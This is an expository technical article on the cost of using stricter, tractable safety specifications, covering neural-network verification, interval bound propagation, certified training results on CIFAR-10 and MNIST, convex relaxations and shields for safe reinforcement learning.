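# The price of tractable conservative approximations in safety specifications

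## How a safety specification is tightened so that it can be checked

A safety specification precisely defines which behaviours of a system are safe. Engineers write specifications for neural networks, robots, computer programs and factory machines. Deciding exactly whether a system meets its specification often takes more time or memory than is available, so engineers use a stricter condition that a computer can check. Anything that meets the stricter condition also meets the original, so the substitution lets nothing unsafe through. However, it also rules out some safe behaviour. For example, a robot may brake for a collision that could not have happened, or a compiler may reject a correct program.

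The stricter condition is called a strengthened specification, or a conservative approximation. It is tractable if a computer can decide whether it holds within the time and memory available, at the scale that matters. Mathematical optimisation uses the same approach. *Data-Driven Chance Constrained Programs over Wasserstein Balls* (2018) describes "safe tractable approximations" as smaller sets inside the exact set of permitted solutions. The price of the approximation is the useful behaviour or performance lost by enforcing the smaller set.

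### Specifications, soundness and completeness

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presents specifications for a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The prototype consists of 45 small neural networks that take in the speed and course of the aircraft and of an intruder, and score five advisories ranging from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn. One specification requires the score for "clear of conflict" to be at most 1,500 whenever the intruder is at least 55,947.691 feet away and flying at no more than 60 feet per second, and the aircraft itself is flying at 1,145 feet per second or more. Infinitely many inputs meet these conditions, so testing a sample of them cannot prove that the specification holds.

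*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2018) defines a specification for a system that acts over time as a set of allowed traces, where a trace is the running record of the system's inputs and outputs. It is a safety specification if every forbidden trace reaches a point after which no continuation would make it allowed. "The water level never falls below one litre" is an example.

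A check is sound if it never passes unsafe behaviour, and complete if it passes all safe behaviour. Soundness alone is cheap, since a check that refuses everything has it. Safe behaviour that a check refuses, or cannot prove safe, is a false rejection, and a sound check that is not complete will produce some. (Katz and colleagues use the words slightly differently, of a solver: theirs is sound because both its "yes" and its "no" are correct, and complete because it can always reach one of the two.)

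An adversarial attack is a search for a small change to an input that makes a classifier err. The search usually computes which way to nudge each pixel to increase the error, takes a step, and repeats from many random starting points. A successful attack proves that the classifier is unsafe for that input, but a failed one is only evidence of robustness, because the search may have missed a change that causes an error. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, make the more general point that neither attacks nor testing can guarantee the absence of errors.

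Let R be the set of everything a system can do, and S the set of behaviours its specification allows. The exact check is whether R lies inside S. There seem to be two ways to make this check easier. An engineer can over-approximate the system by replacing R with a simpler set that contains it, or strengthen the specification by replacing S with a simpler set that lies within it. If the check succeeds after either change, R lies inside S. If it fails, R may or may not lie inside S.

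Enlarging the set of possible outputs and tightening the specification are equivalent, as a very small network shows. A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. The network takes an input x between −1 and 1, computes max(0, x) with one ReLU and max(0, −x) with another, and adds the results. Its output is the absolute value of x, which never exceeds 1, so it meets a specification that caps the output at 1.5. A checker that bounds each unit separately finds that each can reach 1 and adds the two to get a limit of 2. It cannot certify the network because it ignores the fact that the two units are never positive together. The checker has enlarged the range of possible outputs from [0, 1] to [0, 2]. Equivalently, it has replaced the condition "the largest sum is at most 1.5" with "the sum of the largest values is at most 1.5". The replacement implies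 the original, because the largest sum never exceeds the sum of the largest values, and it is much easier to check.

### Why exact checks stop scaling

Each ReLU in a network is either active, passing its input on, or inactive, returning zero. Once the state of every unit is fixed, the network is linear, and linear programming can quickly check whether it meets the specification. But a network with n units has up to 2ⁿ combinations of states, so each ACAS Xu network, with 300 units, has up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰. The Reluplex algorithm of Katz and colleagues reduces the number of cases it checks by delaying the split of each unit into active and inactive cases for as long as possible, since many units turn out not to matter for a given specification. In the worst case, as *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) notes, the number of cases still grows exponentially.

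A better algorithm is unlikely to remove that worst case. Katz and colleagues argued that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so it belongs to a large family of problems for which nobody knows a method that is fast on every instance. They encode 3-SAT, a standard problem in that family, as a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each joining three true-or-false variables or their negations with "or", and the question is whether some assignment makes every clause true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU can evaluate a clause, because 1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)) equals 1 if at least one of the clause's terms q₁, q₂ and q₃ is 1, and 0 if none is. Adding up the clauses gives a network whose output can equal the number of clauses only if the formula has a solution. A fast exact checker for networks could therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly.

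Sälzer and Lange found and repaired flaws in this proof, including the way it forces continuous inputs to behave like zeros and ones. They also showed that the problem stays hard for networks with one hidden layer and a single output. The difficulty comes from the number of units that can switch rather than from depth, since the problem can be solved in polynomial time for any fixed number of these units.

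Rice's theorem, published in 1953, states that no algorithm can decide, for every program, any non-trivial property of what the program computes. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. More computing time does not help. So a checker that always finishes and never passes an unsafe program must reject some safe ones.

Worst-case theorems don't rule out good results on particular networks, and an annual competition measures how good those results are. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (94%), proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. That is far beyond what Reluplex could do in 2017, but it is not a success rate for networks in everyday use, because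 most of the competition's networks are small. The team that proposed its vision transformers (a type of image network) reduced their layers and internal width because full-sized ones are so hard to verify. The reduced versions have about 70,000 parameters.

Even at this scale, a time limit can make a checker that is complete in theory incomplete in practice. One set of problems in the competition comes from six image classifiers whose developers had trained them to be provable. α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 checks and failed to finish 2,994. For one classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, widening the network raised the number of unfinished checks from 658 to 1,433 in 10,000. Its standard accuracy, the share of unperturbed test images it classifies correctly, rose from 83.54% to 85.37%. Its certified accuracy, the share classified correctly with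 a proof that no allowed perturbation changes the answer, fell from 66.04% to 60.28%. We can't tell from these figures whether the wider network is really less robust. If every unfinished check concerned a safe image, the wider network's true score would be 74.6%, against at most 72.6% for the narrower one.

The competition's scoring shows that the field puts soundness ahead of answering every question. A correct answer earns 10 points, a timeout earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150. Soundness is harder to achieve in software than on paper, because proofs usually assume exact arithmetic and computers round numbers. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a required counterexample, including the winner, which did so once.

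### Where the price falls

Engineers use strengthened specifications at three points in the life of a system, and the price looks different at each.

When the system is already finished, a failed check yields the verdict "unknown". The system is unchanged, but its owner has no proof and may be unable to use it where one is required. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives an example from GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters. The method computes an approximate error margin for the model's next-word prediction and multiplies it by a safety factor. With a factor of 1.5, some certificates were wrong. A factor of 2.0 removed every wrong certificate that the tests could detect, but cut the share of cases certified at one perturbation size from 54% to 40%. The share fell this much even though the safety factor rests on testing rather than proof, and so provides a weaker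 kind of soundness than the competition demands.

Developers can also include the check in training and adjust the system until it passes. The check then returns "unknown" far less often, but the system loses something, usually accuracy on ordinary inputs. Classifiers trained with interval bounds, which track the lowest and highest value of every unit, have this drawback. Convex relaxations, which draw a tighter but still simple shape around what each unit can do, are used mostly to check networks after training.

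The last option is to check each action while the system runs. Alshiekh and colleagues call the component that does this a shield. It sits between a learning agent and its environment and corrects any action that would violate the specification, which limits the actions the agent can take. A related method keeps a robot inside one simple region at a time, which rules out routes that would leave that region.

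A shield needs a model of the environment to look ahead. Alshiekh and colleagues require this model to be conservative, meaning that any sequence of events that can happen in reality must also be possible in the model. One of their examples is a 100-litre water tank that must not overflow. While the valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second and between 0 and 1 flow out. A valve that has just switched must keep its setting for at least three seconds. Opening the valve may therefore add as much as 6 litres before it can be closed, so a shield has to forbid opening once the level reaches 94. Suppose the real pipe never delivers more than 1.2 litres a second. Three seconds would then add at most 3.6 litres, and a shield built on the conservative model would block safe openings at 94, 95 and 96 litres. Alshiekh and colleagues ask that a shield interfere as little as possible, but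 they define this relative to the model, so differences between the model and the real tank can still cause false rejections.

### Measuring the price

The performance lost by strengthening a specification is the best performance that any system can reach under the original specification minus the best that any system can reach under the strengthened one. This difference is never negative, because every system that meets the strengthened specification also meets the original.

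Engineers rarely know the best performance the original condition permits, because they adopt the approximation when they cannot compute with that condition. Many experiments compare the restricted system with an unrestricted one instead. This overstates the performance lost to the approximation, because part of the difference comes from the safety requirement itself and would remain with a perfect check. On problems small enough to solve exactly, the restricted system can be compared with the best one the original condition permits. For classifiers, the true share of robust answers lies between the certified accuracy and the accuracy that survives attack, so the share of false rejections can be no larger than the gap between the two.

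Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim named this quantity in *The Price of Robustness* (2004), a paper on linear programmes with uncertain data. A linear programme maximises some total, such as profit, subject to limits of the form a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ ≤ b. Suppose each coefficient may drift from its expected value by up to a known amount. The most cautious planner requires the limit to hold even if all n coefficients take their worst values at once, which hardly ever happens. Bertsimas and Sim let the planner choose a number Γ and require the limit to hold whenever no more than Γ coefficients take their worst values. Setting Γ to zero ignores the uncertainty, and setting it to n restores full caution. The problem remains a linear programme, so it is easy to solve. If the coefficients drift independently and symmetrically, the chance of breaking the limit is no more than roughly 1 − Φ((Γ − 1)/√n),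 where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

"The Price of Robustness" tests its method on a knapsack problem in which the goal is to pack as much value as possible from 200 items into a capacity of 4,000, when each item's weight may be off by 10%. Ignoring the uncertainty, the best value is 5,592. Full protection lowers it to 5,283, a loss of 5.5%. With a budget of 36.8, which protects against about 37 weights being off at once, the value is 5,506, a loss of 1.54%, and the chance of overloading the knapsack is at most 0.57%.

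Both percentages are measured against the plan that ignores uncertainty, which is not safe. A fairer comparison uses the best plan that meets the planner's actual specification. Suppose that specification allows the knapsack to overload at most 1% of the time. The budgeted plan meets it with a value of 5,506, so the best plan under that specification is worth at least that much. A planner who enforces full protection instead gives up at least 223 units, or 4% of the original value, for protection that the specification does not require. It is harder to establish how much more than 5,506 the best plan could be worth, because probability limits of this kind are difficult to compute with exactly. *The Scaling Behaviors in Achieving High Reliability via Chance-Constrained Optimization* (2025) addresses this gap for another common approximation, which limits the average of the worst outcomes instead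 of their probability. When the permitted chance of failure is very small, a single constant essentially determines how conservative that approximation is.

### Lost behaviour and bypassed safeguards

There are two questions to ask about each of the cases that follow, from image classifiers to AI agents: how much useful behaviour does the strengthened specification rule out, and do people respond by weakening or bypassing the safeguard? Someone who has seen a check reject correct work several times has a reason to switch it off. If enough people do, a strict specification may protect less in practice than a looser one they would have left alone.

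Some such responses do not defeat the design. Designers sometimes relax the specification openly. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an overview of the field, notes that no shield can exist where no action is safe, and that the practical solution is then to lower the safety requirements if possible. Other systems have an escape hatch, an official way to switch off the check for a marked part of the system. A bypass, by contrast, defeats the safeguard in a way its designers did not intend.

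A bypass alone is weak evidence that a check is over-restrictive, because people also bypass safety measures that are inconvenient. Some drivers don't wear seat belts, which make no false rejections, and a worker may tie back a machine guard because it slows the job, even if it has never stopped the machine unnecessarily. A study that attributes bypassing to over-restriction must separate the effect of false rejections from that of inconvenience. The most convincing design would make the check more accurate without changing the effort of complying with it, then measure whether people bypass it less. Comparing accurate and inaccurate alarms that the same people handle in the same workplace is nearly as good. Asking people for their reasons is weaker, because it is easier to blame a faulty check than to admit being in a hurry.

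It also matters which refusals people override. Someone who overrides only false refusals recovers the lost behaviour and does no harm, so a high override rate may mean that users are skilfully correcting a crude check. Overriding does damage when it becomes a habit and people start to override correct refusals too. A study can detect this only if someone has reviewed each refusal to judge whether it was correct.

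## Interval bounds: image classifiers trained to be provable

An image classifier uses an image's pixel values to score each class, and its answer is the class with the highest score. The usual safety specification is robustness, which requires the answer to be correct and to stay correct when each pixel value shifts by up to a small limit ε, called the radius. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so a radius of 2/255 lets each value move by up to two steps, a change people can hardly see. CIFAR-10 photographs have 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so the allowed versions of one photograph fill a 3,072-dimensional box.

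Interval bound propagation (IBP) checks this specification with the least computation. It passes the box through the network one layer at a time. The values a layer can produce usually form a complicated shape, which IBP encloses in a new box before moving to the next layer. The final box contains every output the network can produce from inputs in the original box, so the check is sound.

### Carrying a box through a network

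A box has a centre μ and a radius r, both of them lists of numbers, and its i-th coordinate ranges from μᵢ − rᵢ to μᵢ + rᵢ. An affine layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights W and adds a list of constants b. It turns the box into a new one with

centre Wμ + b and radius |W|r,

where |W| is the matrix W with every entry made positive. The absolute values are there because the largest possible output comes from raising every input that has a positive weight and lowering every input that has a negative one, so all the contributions add up. A ReLU is simpler. Its output never falls as its input rises, so an interval from l to u becomes the interval from max(0, l) to max(0, u). Each affine layer needs two matrix multiplications instead of one, which makes the whole check about twice as expensive as classifying a single image.

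At the end, the checker subtracts the score of each wrong class from the score of the right one and computes the lowest value each difference can take. If all these values are positive, no image in the box changes the answer.

Sometimes the bounds are exact. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2025), a benchmark for training methods of this kind, gives the example of a network that computes 2 − max(0, x₁ + x₂) for inputs between −1 and 1. The sum lies in [−2, 2], the ReLU turns that into [0, 2], and subtracting from 2 gives an output in [0, 2]. IBP therefore proves that the output is never negative, and no tighter interval would contain every possible output.

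IBP's bounds can become too loose when the same input reaches the output by two routes. Suppose an input x lies between −1 and 1, and two units each compute max(0, x + 1). Since x + 1 is never negative, both units equal x + 1. The output layer subtracts one from the other, so the output is always 0. IBP gives each unit the interval [0, 2], with centre 1 and radius 1. The output weights are 1 and −1, so the new centre is 1 − 1 = 0, but the new radius is 1 + 1 = 2. This gives an output interval of [−2, 2], so IBP cannot prove that the output stays below 1, even though it does.

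The values of the two units, plotted against each other, lie on the diagonal of a square. A box can only represent the whole square, including the corner where one unit is 2 and the other is 0, a combination that never occurs. Each later layer starts from a box that is already too large, and Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* that the error can grow exponentially with depth. IBP proves very little about networks that were not trained for it.

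### Training the network to suit the check

How much the boxes overestimate depends on the weights, which developers choose. In 2018 two groups of researchers began using IBP during training, an approach called certified training.

Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that falls as the score of the right class rises above the others. To make a network robust, a developer would like to reduce the worst loss that any image in the box can cause. Computing that exactly is as hard as verifying the network, so developers use one of two substitutes. Adversarial training runs an attack and uses the loss at the image it finds. The attack may miss the worst image, so this loss can be too low. Certified training replaces each score difference with its interval lower bound, which gives a loss that can be too high:

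loss at the attacked image ≤ true worst loss ≤ interval loss.

Lowering the interval loss also lowers the true worst loss and makes the final check more likely to succeed, but it restricts the network. Large weights that cancel each other out, as in the x minus x example, don't harm the network's real output, but their sizes add up in |W|, so training shrinks them. Balauca and colleagues describe this effect as severe regularisation, meaning that the network can use only part of its capacity, and standard accuracy falls. Early training is also unstable, so developers usually start with a radius of zero and raise it gradually.

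### What provability costs on CIFAR-10

*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) directly compares two seven-layer networks of the same design. De Palma first trained a "teacher" adversarially, then trained a "student" to imitate the teacher's internal features, with a loss based partly on IBP to keep the student provable. The attack in the table is AutoAttack, a standard battery of attacks.

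| CIFAR-10 radius | Network | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Provable student | 81.55% | 70.71% | 64.4% |
| 2/255 | Adversarially trained teacher | 88.23% | 73.26% | 1.2% |
| 8/255 | Provable student | 55.13% | 36.80% | 35.8% |
| 8/255 | Adversarially trained teacher | 78.16% | 41.62% | 0.0% |

The teacher's certified accuracy is easy to misread. De Palma gave a complete verifier up to 600 seconds per image on the first 500 test images, and at the smaller radius it proved six of them robust. That doesn't mean the other 494 were fragile. AutoAttack failed to break the teacher's answer on 73% of the test set, and for most of those images the verifier simply ran out of time. The true share of robust answers could be anywhere between about 1% and 73%. Mao and colleagues had the same experience with their own adversarially trained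 networks: none of the first ten images yielded a proof within 1,000 seconds. For the student the range is far narrower, roughly 64% to 71% at the smaller radius. (These ranges are approximate, because the attacks covered the whole test set and the proofs only 500 images.)

So the student's main benefit is provability rather than extra robustness. Under attack, it does slightly worse than its teacher at both radii. Its robustness can be proved on most of the images where a proof could exist, but its standard accuracy is 6.7 percentage points lower at 2/255 and 23 points lower at 8/255.

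Part of the total loss in accuracy has nothing to do with intervals. Mao and colleagues report a standard accuracy of 91.27% for a network of this design with ordinary training. At the larger radius, accuracy falls by about 13 points when developers train against attacks and by another 23 when they also want proofs. At the smaller radius, the two drops are about 3 and 7 points. The second drop is the better estimate of the loss due to intervals, since the first reflects the demand for robustness itself. The estimate could be too high if the teacher is less robust than the attacks suggest, because some of its accuracy would then be unavailable under the original specification, or too low if the best robust network is better than this teacher.

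Little of the accuracy lost to interval bounds comes from false rejections. In the benchmark of Mao and colleagues, a network trained with IBP alone at 8/255 had a certified accuracy of 35.28% and an accuracy under attack of 35.48%, so the verifier failed to prove at most 20 robust answers among the 10,000 test images. Most of the loss is in the network's standard accuracy, which was only 48.51%.

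The loss in standard accuracy and the share of images certified also vary with the task. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, IBP training at a radius of 0.3 (on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1) lowers standard accuracy by only about one point, from 99.50% to 98.54%, and certifies 93.80% of the images. On the large ImageNet collection, with images shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels, De Palma's method certifies about 14%, even at the much smaller radius of 1/255.

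### The paradox of certified training

In practice, tighter bounds make a worse training target, even though loose bounds cause false rejections. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained the same small convolutional network on MNIST at radius 0.3 with five kinds of bound, and certified each trained network with the bound used to train it. They measured each bound's tightness by how many images it could certify, across a range of radii, on a separate network with ordinary training. A higher figure means a tighter bound.

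| Bound used in training | Tightness | Continuous | Low sensitivity | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | yes | yes | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | no | yes | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | no | no | 75.4% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | yes | no | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | no | no | 70.2% |

CROWN tracks how each unit depends on the input by enclosing every ReLU between two straight lines. It is the tightest of the five, but it is more than 16 points behind plain intervals. The pattern held across four datasets, with one small exception. On a dense network for images of clothing, CROWN-IBP reached 41.1%, compared with 40.4% for IBP.

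Jovanović and colleagues also proved that tightness itself cannot cause the worse results. If one bound is strictly tighter than another, it certifies every image the looser one certifies on any given network. With the weights that give the looser bound its best score, the tighter bound certifies at least as many images, so its own best score is at least as high. A perfect optimiser would therefore never do worse with the tighter bound. The theorem applies to hBox and IBP because hBox is provably tighter, whereas CROWN has only been observed to be tighter than IBP. But training with hBox also gives worse results than training with IBP, so the cause must be how training searches for good weights.

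Training uses gradient descent, which computes the slope of the loss at the current weights and takes a small step downhill. Jovanović and colleagues found two properties of a bound that interfere with this.

CROWN's bounds are not continuous in the network's weights. When a ReLU may be either active or inactive, CROWN chooses between two lower lines, and a tiny change in the weights can flip the choice. Consider a network that computes max(0, x + w) + 1 for x between −1 and 1, where w is the only weight. For w between −1 and 1, the true minimum of the output is always 1, and IBP finds it. CROWN also gives 1 while w is zero or below, but as soon as w becomes positive it switches lines, and its lower bound drops to w, which is close to zero. The slope on either side of the jump does not reflect the drop, so gradient descent can step across it and fail to recover. In a large network, every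 ReLU is a possible source of such a jump.

The other property is sensitivity, which describes how complicated the loss becomes as the weights move. Jovanović and colleagues shifted the first layer's weights by δ and wrote the final bounds as a ratio of two polynomials in δ. For IBP the degree is 1, so the bounds are made of straight pieces. For CROWN and DeepZ the degree can be as high as 2·3ᴮ·Mᴮ⁺¹, where M is the number of units in a layer and B is the number of ReLU layers after the first. With two ReLU layers of 100 units each, the degree can be up to 60,000. Functions of such high degree can have many dips where gradient descent gets stuck.

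The five methods in the table differ in other ways too, so the comparison can't establish that these two properties are the cause. Jovanović and colleagues tested this more directly by deliberately loosening IBP, widening every interval before each ReLU. In one version the extra width was constant. In others it depended on the interval's endpoints and jumped as the weights changed, but never exceeded the constant amount. With the constant width set to 1, certified accuracy was 80.0%. A version with few jumps did slightly better, at 81.8%, presumably because it was tighter. When the jumps were a thousand times as frequent, accuracy fell to 57.0% on average and varied widely between runs. Tightness therefore helps, but frequent discontinuities can outweigh its benefit.

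The tight bounds proved hard to fix directly. Jovanović and colleagues generated many variants, but changes that improved one property often worsened another, and no variant beat IBP.

### Smoothing the loss

Balauca and colleagues changed the loss and kept the same bounds. Their method, Gaussian loss smoothing, replaces the loss at the current weights with its average over nearby weights drawn from a Gaussian distribution. Averaging smooths out abrupt jumps in the loss and makes shallow local minima shallower. They proved that, under mild conditions, the smoothed loss is continuous and has a gradient everywhere. Computing the exact average would take too much computation, so they estimated it from random samples in two ways.

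The experiment also tests Jovanović and colleagues' explanation. If an awkward loss surface holds tight bounds back, they should overtake IBP once the surface is smooth. At small radii they did. On MNIST at radius 0.1, a small network trained without smoothing reached a certified accuracy of 91.23% with IBP and 90.04% with CROWN. With the more thorough form of smoothing, IBP fell to 87.02% and CROWN rose to 91.53%. IBP got worse because the sampled gradients are crude and its loss had no cliffs for smoothing to remove. Balauca and colleagues certified every network with the same complete verifier, so differences in how strictly the networks were checked do not explain the reversal.

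On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, combining CROWN with the less compute-intensive form of smoothing gave a network of 1.25 million parameters a standard accuracy of 72.64% and a certified accuracy of 59.34%. The best competing method on that network reached 70.60% and 56.36%, so the tighter approximation improved both measures.

This success has two limits. CROWN's bounds take so much computation that Balauca and colleagues could not use them to train the usual seven-layer network, which has about 17 million parameters, and interval-based methods get better results on that network than smoothing does on the smaller one. Smoothing also failed to help at the larger radius of 8/255, where normal IBP training of a small CIFAR-10 network certified 25.72% of images and smoothed CROWN training certified 22.19%.

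### Mixing attacks with bounds

The approach that most researchers now take keeps the intervals and applies them less strictly. An attack gives a loss that is too low and IBP gives one that is too high, so a mixture may come closer to the true worst case than either. Three methods do this in slightly different ways:

- SABR runs an attack, draws a small box around the image it finds, and applies IBP to that box instead of the full one.
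- MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the two losses, α × interval loss + (1 − α) × attack loss.
- CC-IBP averages the score differences first and computes a single loss from the result. De Palma's student uses this loss.

None of these losses is sound, since a network can do well on them and still be fragile somewhere in the full box. This is acceptable because the losses only guide training. A complete verifier, which splits hard cases into easier ones, then checks each image over the full box. Researchers relaxed the over-restrictive condition only for training and kept the final check as strict as before.

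In the benchmark of Mao and colleagues, switching from IBP to MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 produced large gains at the smaller radius, 2/255, raising standard accuracy from 67.49% to 78.82% and certified accuracy from 55.99% to 64.41%. At 8/255, standard accuracy rose from 48.51% to 54.28%, but certified accuracy rose only from 35.28% to 35.41%.

Learning from a teacher improves accuracy a little more. De Palma compared CC-IBP with and without a teacher over six runs each. At 2/255, the teacher raised average standard accuracy from 79.83% to 81.59% and certified accuracy from 63.51% to 64.43%. At 8/255, only standard accuracy improved clearly. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) trained the student to imitate the teacher's final class probabilities instead of its internal features. The resulting networks reached certified accuracies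 of 65.08% at 2/255 and 35.84% at 8/255, the best for ReLU networks in the paper's comparison, but their standard accuracy was somewhat lower than that of De Palma's networks.

### How much progress the figures show

Each of these methods has many settings, and researchers usually report one configuration that compares well with earlier work. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) tuned every method equally, with 300 automated trials on each benchmark. They kept every configuration that no other beat on both standard and certified accuracy, rather than picking one winner.

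The older methods were better than their reputation. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, one tuned configuration of plain IBP reached 71.40% standard accuracy and 55.54% certified accuracy, compared with 66.84% and 52.85% in an earlier paper. CROWN-IBP improved by more than five points on both measures. The newer methods still had a clear lead at this radius, with MTL-IBP reaching 79.87% and 64.54%.

At radius 8/255, the lead almost disappeared. Tuned IBP had a standard accuracy of 52.59% and a certified accuracy of 35.09%. One tuned SABR network had 54.93% and 34.96%, and one tuned MTL-IBP network had 55.29% and 34.49%. Kaulen and colleagues treat differences of half a point or less as insignificant because results vary by about that much between training runs. They conclude that performance at large radii has improved only marginally since interval-based training began. On MNIST at radius 0.3, where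 every leading method certifies about 94%, they suspect that interval training has reached its limit.

They also found that the published figures are too high. Researchers in this field commonly use the test images to choose their settings, and then report accuracy on those same images. Kaulen and colleagues did the same in their main experiments so that others could compare the results, but they then repeated the CIFAR-10 tuning with separate images taken from the training data. The networks chosen this way were worse for every method at 2/255 and nearly always worse at 8/255. Provable classifiers are therefore probably somewhat less accurate on new photographs than in the published benchmarks, including that of Mao and colleagues.

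The newer methods also move some of the computation from training to verification. With its originally published settings, MTL-IBP had a certified accuracy of 63.24% at 2/255 after complete verification, but only 51.35% with CROWN alone. Kaulen and colleagues needed 1,311 hours to verify the MTL-IBP networks they had selected for that benchmark. Reducing the time limit per image from 1,000 seconds to 100 cut this to 208 hours and did not change which networks ranked highest. That is still far too slow for a classifier that has to certify each image as it arrives, as De Palma also acknowledges.

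The stagnation at 8/255 may be specific to ReLU networks with interval bounds. Melis and colleagues list SortNet with a certified accuracy of 40.39% and a standard accuracy of 54.84% at this radius. SortNet uses a different kind of network, designed so that its output can never change faster than its input, which gives a bound without propagating boxes. At 2/255, however, its certified accuracy of 56.94% is only slightly above the 55.99% of plain IBP, and well below the 64% or 65% that the newer methods reach by combining attacks with bounds.

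### What intervals can and cannot prove in principle

Do these results reflect a mathematical limit on interval analysis? Two theorems seem to give opposite answers.

*The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) gives the discouraging result. Place three points on a line, at −2, 0 and 2. A network must give a positive output for the middle point and a negative output for the outer two. Neighbouring points are 2 apart, so a perfect classifier could be robust at every radius below 1. One such classifier is 1 − |x|, which needs only the two ReLUs of the absolute-value network described earlier. IBP again bounds each ReLU separately, even though the two are never positive together, so if x ranges from −r to r it gives a lower bound of 1 − 2r. It can therefore prove the middle point robust only for radii below ½, although the network is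 robust for every radius below 1.

Mirman and colleagues showed that no ReLU network of any size or shape closes this gap completely. If IBP could prove all three points at every radius below 1, the output would be positive between −1 and 1 and negative just outside, so it would be 0 at both −1 and 1. They proved that whenever a ReLU network gives the same output at two points, some interval strictly between them has IBP bounds that include that output. Here, some interval strictly between −1 and 1 has bounds that include 0. A box around the middle point with a radius below 1 contains that interval, so the proof fails at that radius.

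The same group proved the encouraging theorem. *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2019) shows that, for any continuous function on a closed and bounded region and any tolerance δ above zero, some ReLU network approximates the function and has IBP bounds on every box in the region that are within δ of the function's true minimum and maximum over that box.

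The two theorems are compatible because a suitable network exists for every radius below 1, but no single network works for all of them. Suppose we want to prove the three points at a radius of 0.99. We can pick a function that equals 1 from −0.99 to 0.99, falls steeply to −1 by ±1.01, and stays there. With a tolerance of ½, the encouraging theorem guarantees a network whose IBP bounds stay above ½ on the middle box and below −½ on the outer two, which proves all three points. For a radius of 0.999, we need a steeper function and a new network.

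Mirman and colleagues also prove a result for a fixed radius, which applies only to networks with one hidden layer. They consider a row of points spaced 2 apart with alternating labels. For a radius α of at most 1, IBP cannot prove any such network robust at ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 or more of these points, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. At a radius of ½, that is nine points. IBP fails here even though a network with one hidden layer can classify the whole row robustly. This doesn't contradict the encouraging theorem either, since that theorem allows deeper networks, and later work that Mirman and colleagues cite shows that two hidden layers are enough.

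The gap between certified and standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 is better explained by the difficulty of finding a suitable network of practical size than by a proof that none exists. Mirman and colleagues present their impossibility results as an explanation for the gap, but this seems too strong, because the benchmarks fix one radius and the classifiers have several layers, so neither result applies. If an accurate and robust classifier exists at 8/255, some ReLU network approximates it closely enough for IBP to prove nearly everything that is true of it. The theorem that guarantees this network does not limit its size or give an efficient way to train it, and Mirman and colleagues cite a proof that converting an arbitrary network into a form suitable for intervals is NP-hard.

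## Convex relaxations: checking networks that are already trained

Interval bounds work well only on networks trained to suit them. Someone who cannot retrain a finished network needs a more precise check, usually a convex relaxation. Convex relaxations represent how each unit's output depends on its input, which interval bounds do not, so they need more computation but cause fewer false rejections.

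### The triangle relaxation

A shape is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Computers can quickly find the lowest value of a linear score over a convex shape with flat sides, because this is a linear programme. The graph of a ReLU is not convex if it bends within the range of possible inputs. A convex relaxation replaces the bent graph with a convex shape that contains it.

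Suppose a ReLU's input x lies between l and u. If the input cannot change sign, the unit is stable, its graph is a straight line, and no relaxation is necessary. If l is negative and u is positive, the unit is unstable, and three inequalities enclose its output y:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l).

The third inequality keeps the output on or below the straight line joining the two ends of the graph. Together the three inequalities form a triangle, the smallest convex shape that contains the graph. For inputs between −1 and 1, the upper limit is (x + 1)/2. At x = 0 the true output is 0, but the triangle allows anything up to 0.5. For inputs between l and u, this gap at zero is −ul/(u − l), which grows as the input range widens. For inputs between −10 and 10 it is 5.

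To check a network, a linear programme combines the triangles with the exact equations for the affine layers and finds the lowest value of each score difference. This fixes the first failure of interval bounds described earlier, which occurred on the network that computes the absolute value of x as max(0, x) + max(0, −x). The upper limits for the two units are (x + 1)/2 and (−x + 1)/2, which add up to 1, so the checker can certify that the output stays below 1.5. With the triangle, the checker can also prove the classifier 1 − |x| robust at the points −2, 0 and 2 for every radius below 1, which intervals cannot do for any ReLU network. Baader, Müller and colleagues proved in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) that every convex function of one variable made of straight pieces has a network on which the triangle gives exact bounds.

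### How slack accumulates through layers

With two inputs, the triangle can give too high an upper limit even on a very small network. Let x₁ and x₂ both lie between 0 and 1. A network can compute the larger of them as x₂ + max(0, x₁ − x₂), using one unstable ReLU whose input lies between −1 and 1. When both inputs are 1, the ReLU's input is 0 and the triangle allows an output of 0.5. The checker therefore gets an upper limit of 1.5, compared with 2 from intervals and a true maximum of 1.

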